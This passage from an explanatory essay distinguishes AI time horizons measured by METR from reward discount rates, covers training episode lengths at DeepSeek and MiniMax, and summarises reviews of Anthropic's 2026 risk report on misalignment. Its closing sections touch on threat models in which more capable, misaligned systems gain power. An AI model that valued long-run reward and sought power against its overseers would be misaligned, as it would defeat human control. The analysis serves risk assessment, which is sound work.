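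The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

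AI also performs worse on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measurements with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

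### Why task length is not a discount rate

A model's time horizon measures its ability, while γ measures how much weight later rewards get, so a time horizon of 40 hours does not mean that the model values rewards 40 hours away. A system trained with γ = 0 could complete a week-long project if an overseer's forecasts guided every step, and an agent with γ = 0.9999 could fail at a two-minute task because it lacks the skill.

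The units also differ, and no formula converts a time horizon into a discount rate. METR counts human working time, so an agent that works five times faster than a human finishes a 40-hour task in 8 hours. A large amount of work also isn't necessarily a long task. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

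A developer who wants a model to complete longer tasks will often train it on longer episodes. This also extends how far ahead training counts reward, because nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1 per token. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on answers of up to 65,536 tokens, and MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained M1 on answers of up to 80,000. In both cases the final result counted equally towards every token in the answer.

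These figures come from published methods. Leading companies seldom disclose the episode lengths for their newest agents, so outsiders can't plot the growth of training horizons as METR plots task length. The rise in task length is good evidence that developers want systems that can carry out long projects, which supports the third premise. It is weaker evidence about the first premise, because a model can learn to finish a long project without valuing anything that happens after it.

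### Why the risk from recent systems was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as METR's best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

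A second review drew on much more non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that models available on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk from automated research. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If limited ability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models learn to complete longer tasks, whether or not their discount rates change. More capable systems can also gain power faster, so a given horizon protects less against it. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.
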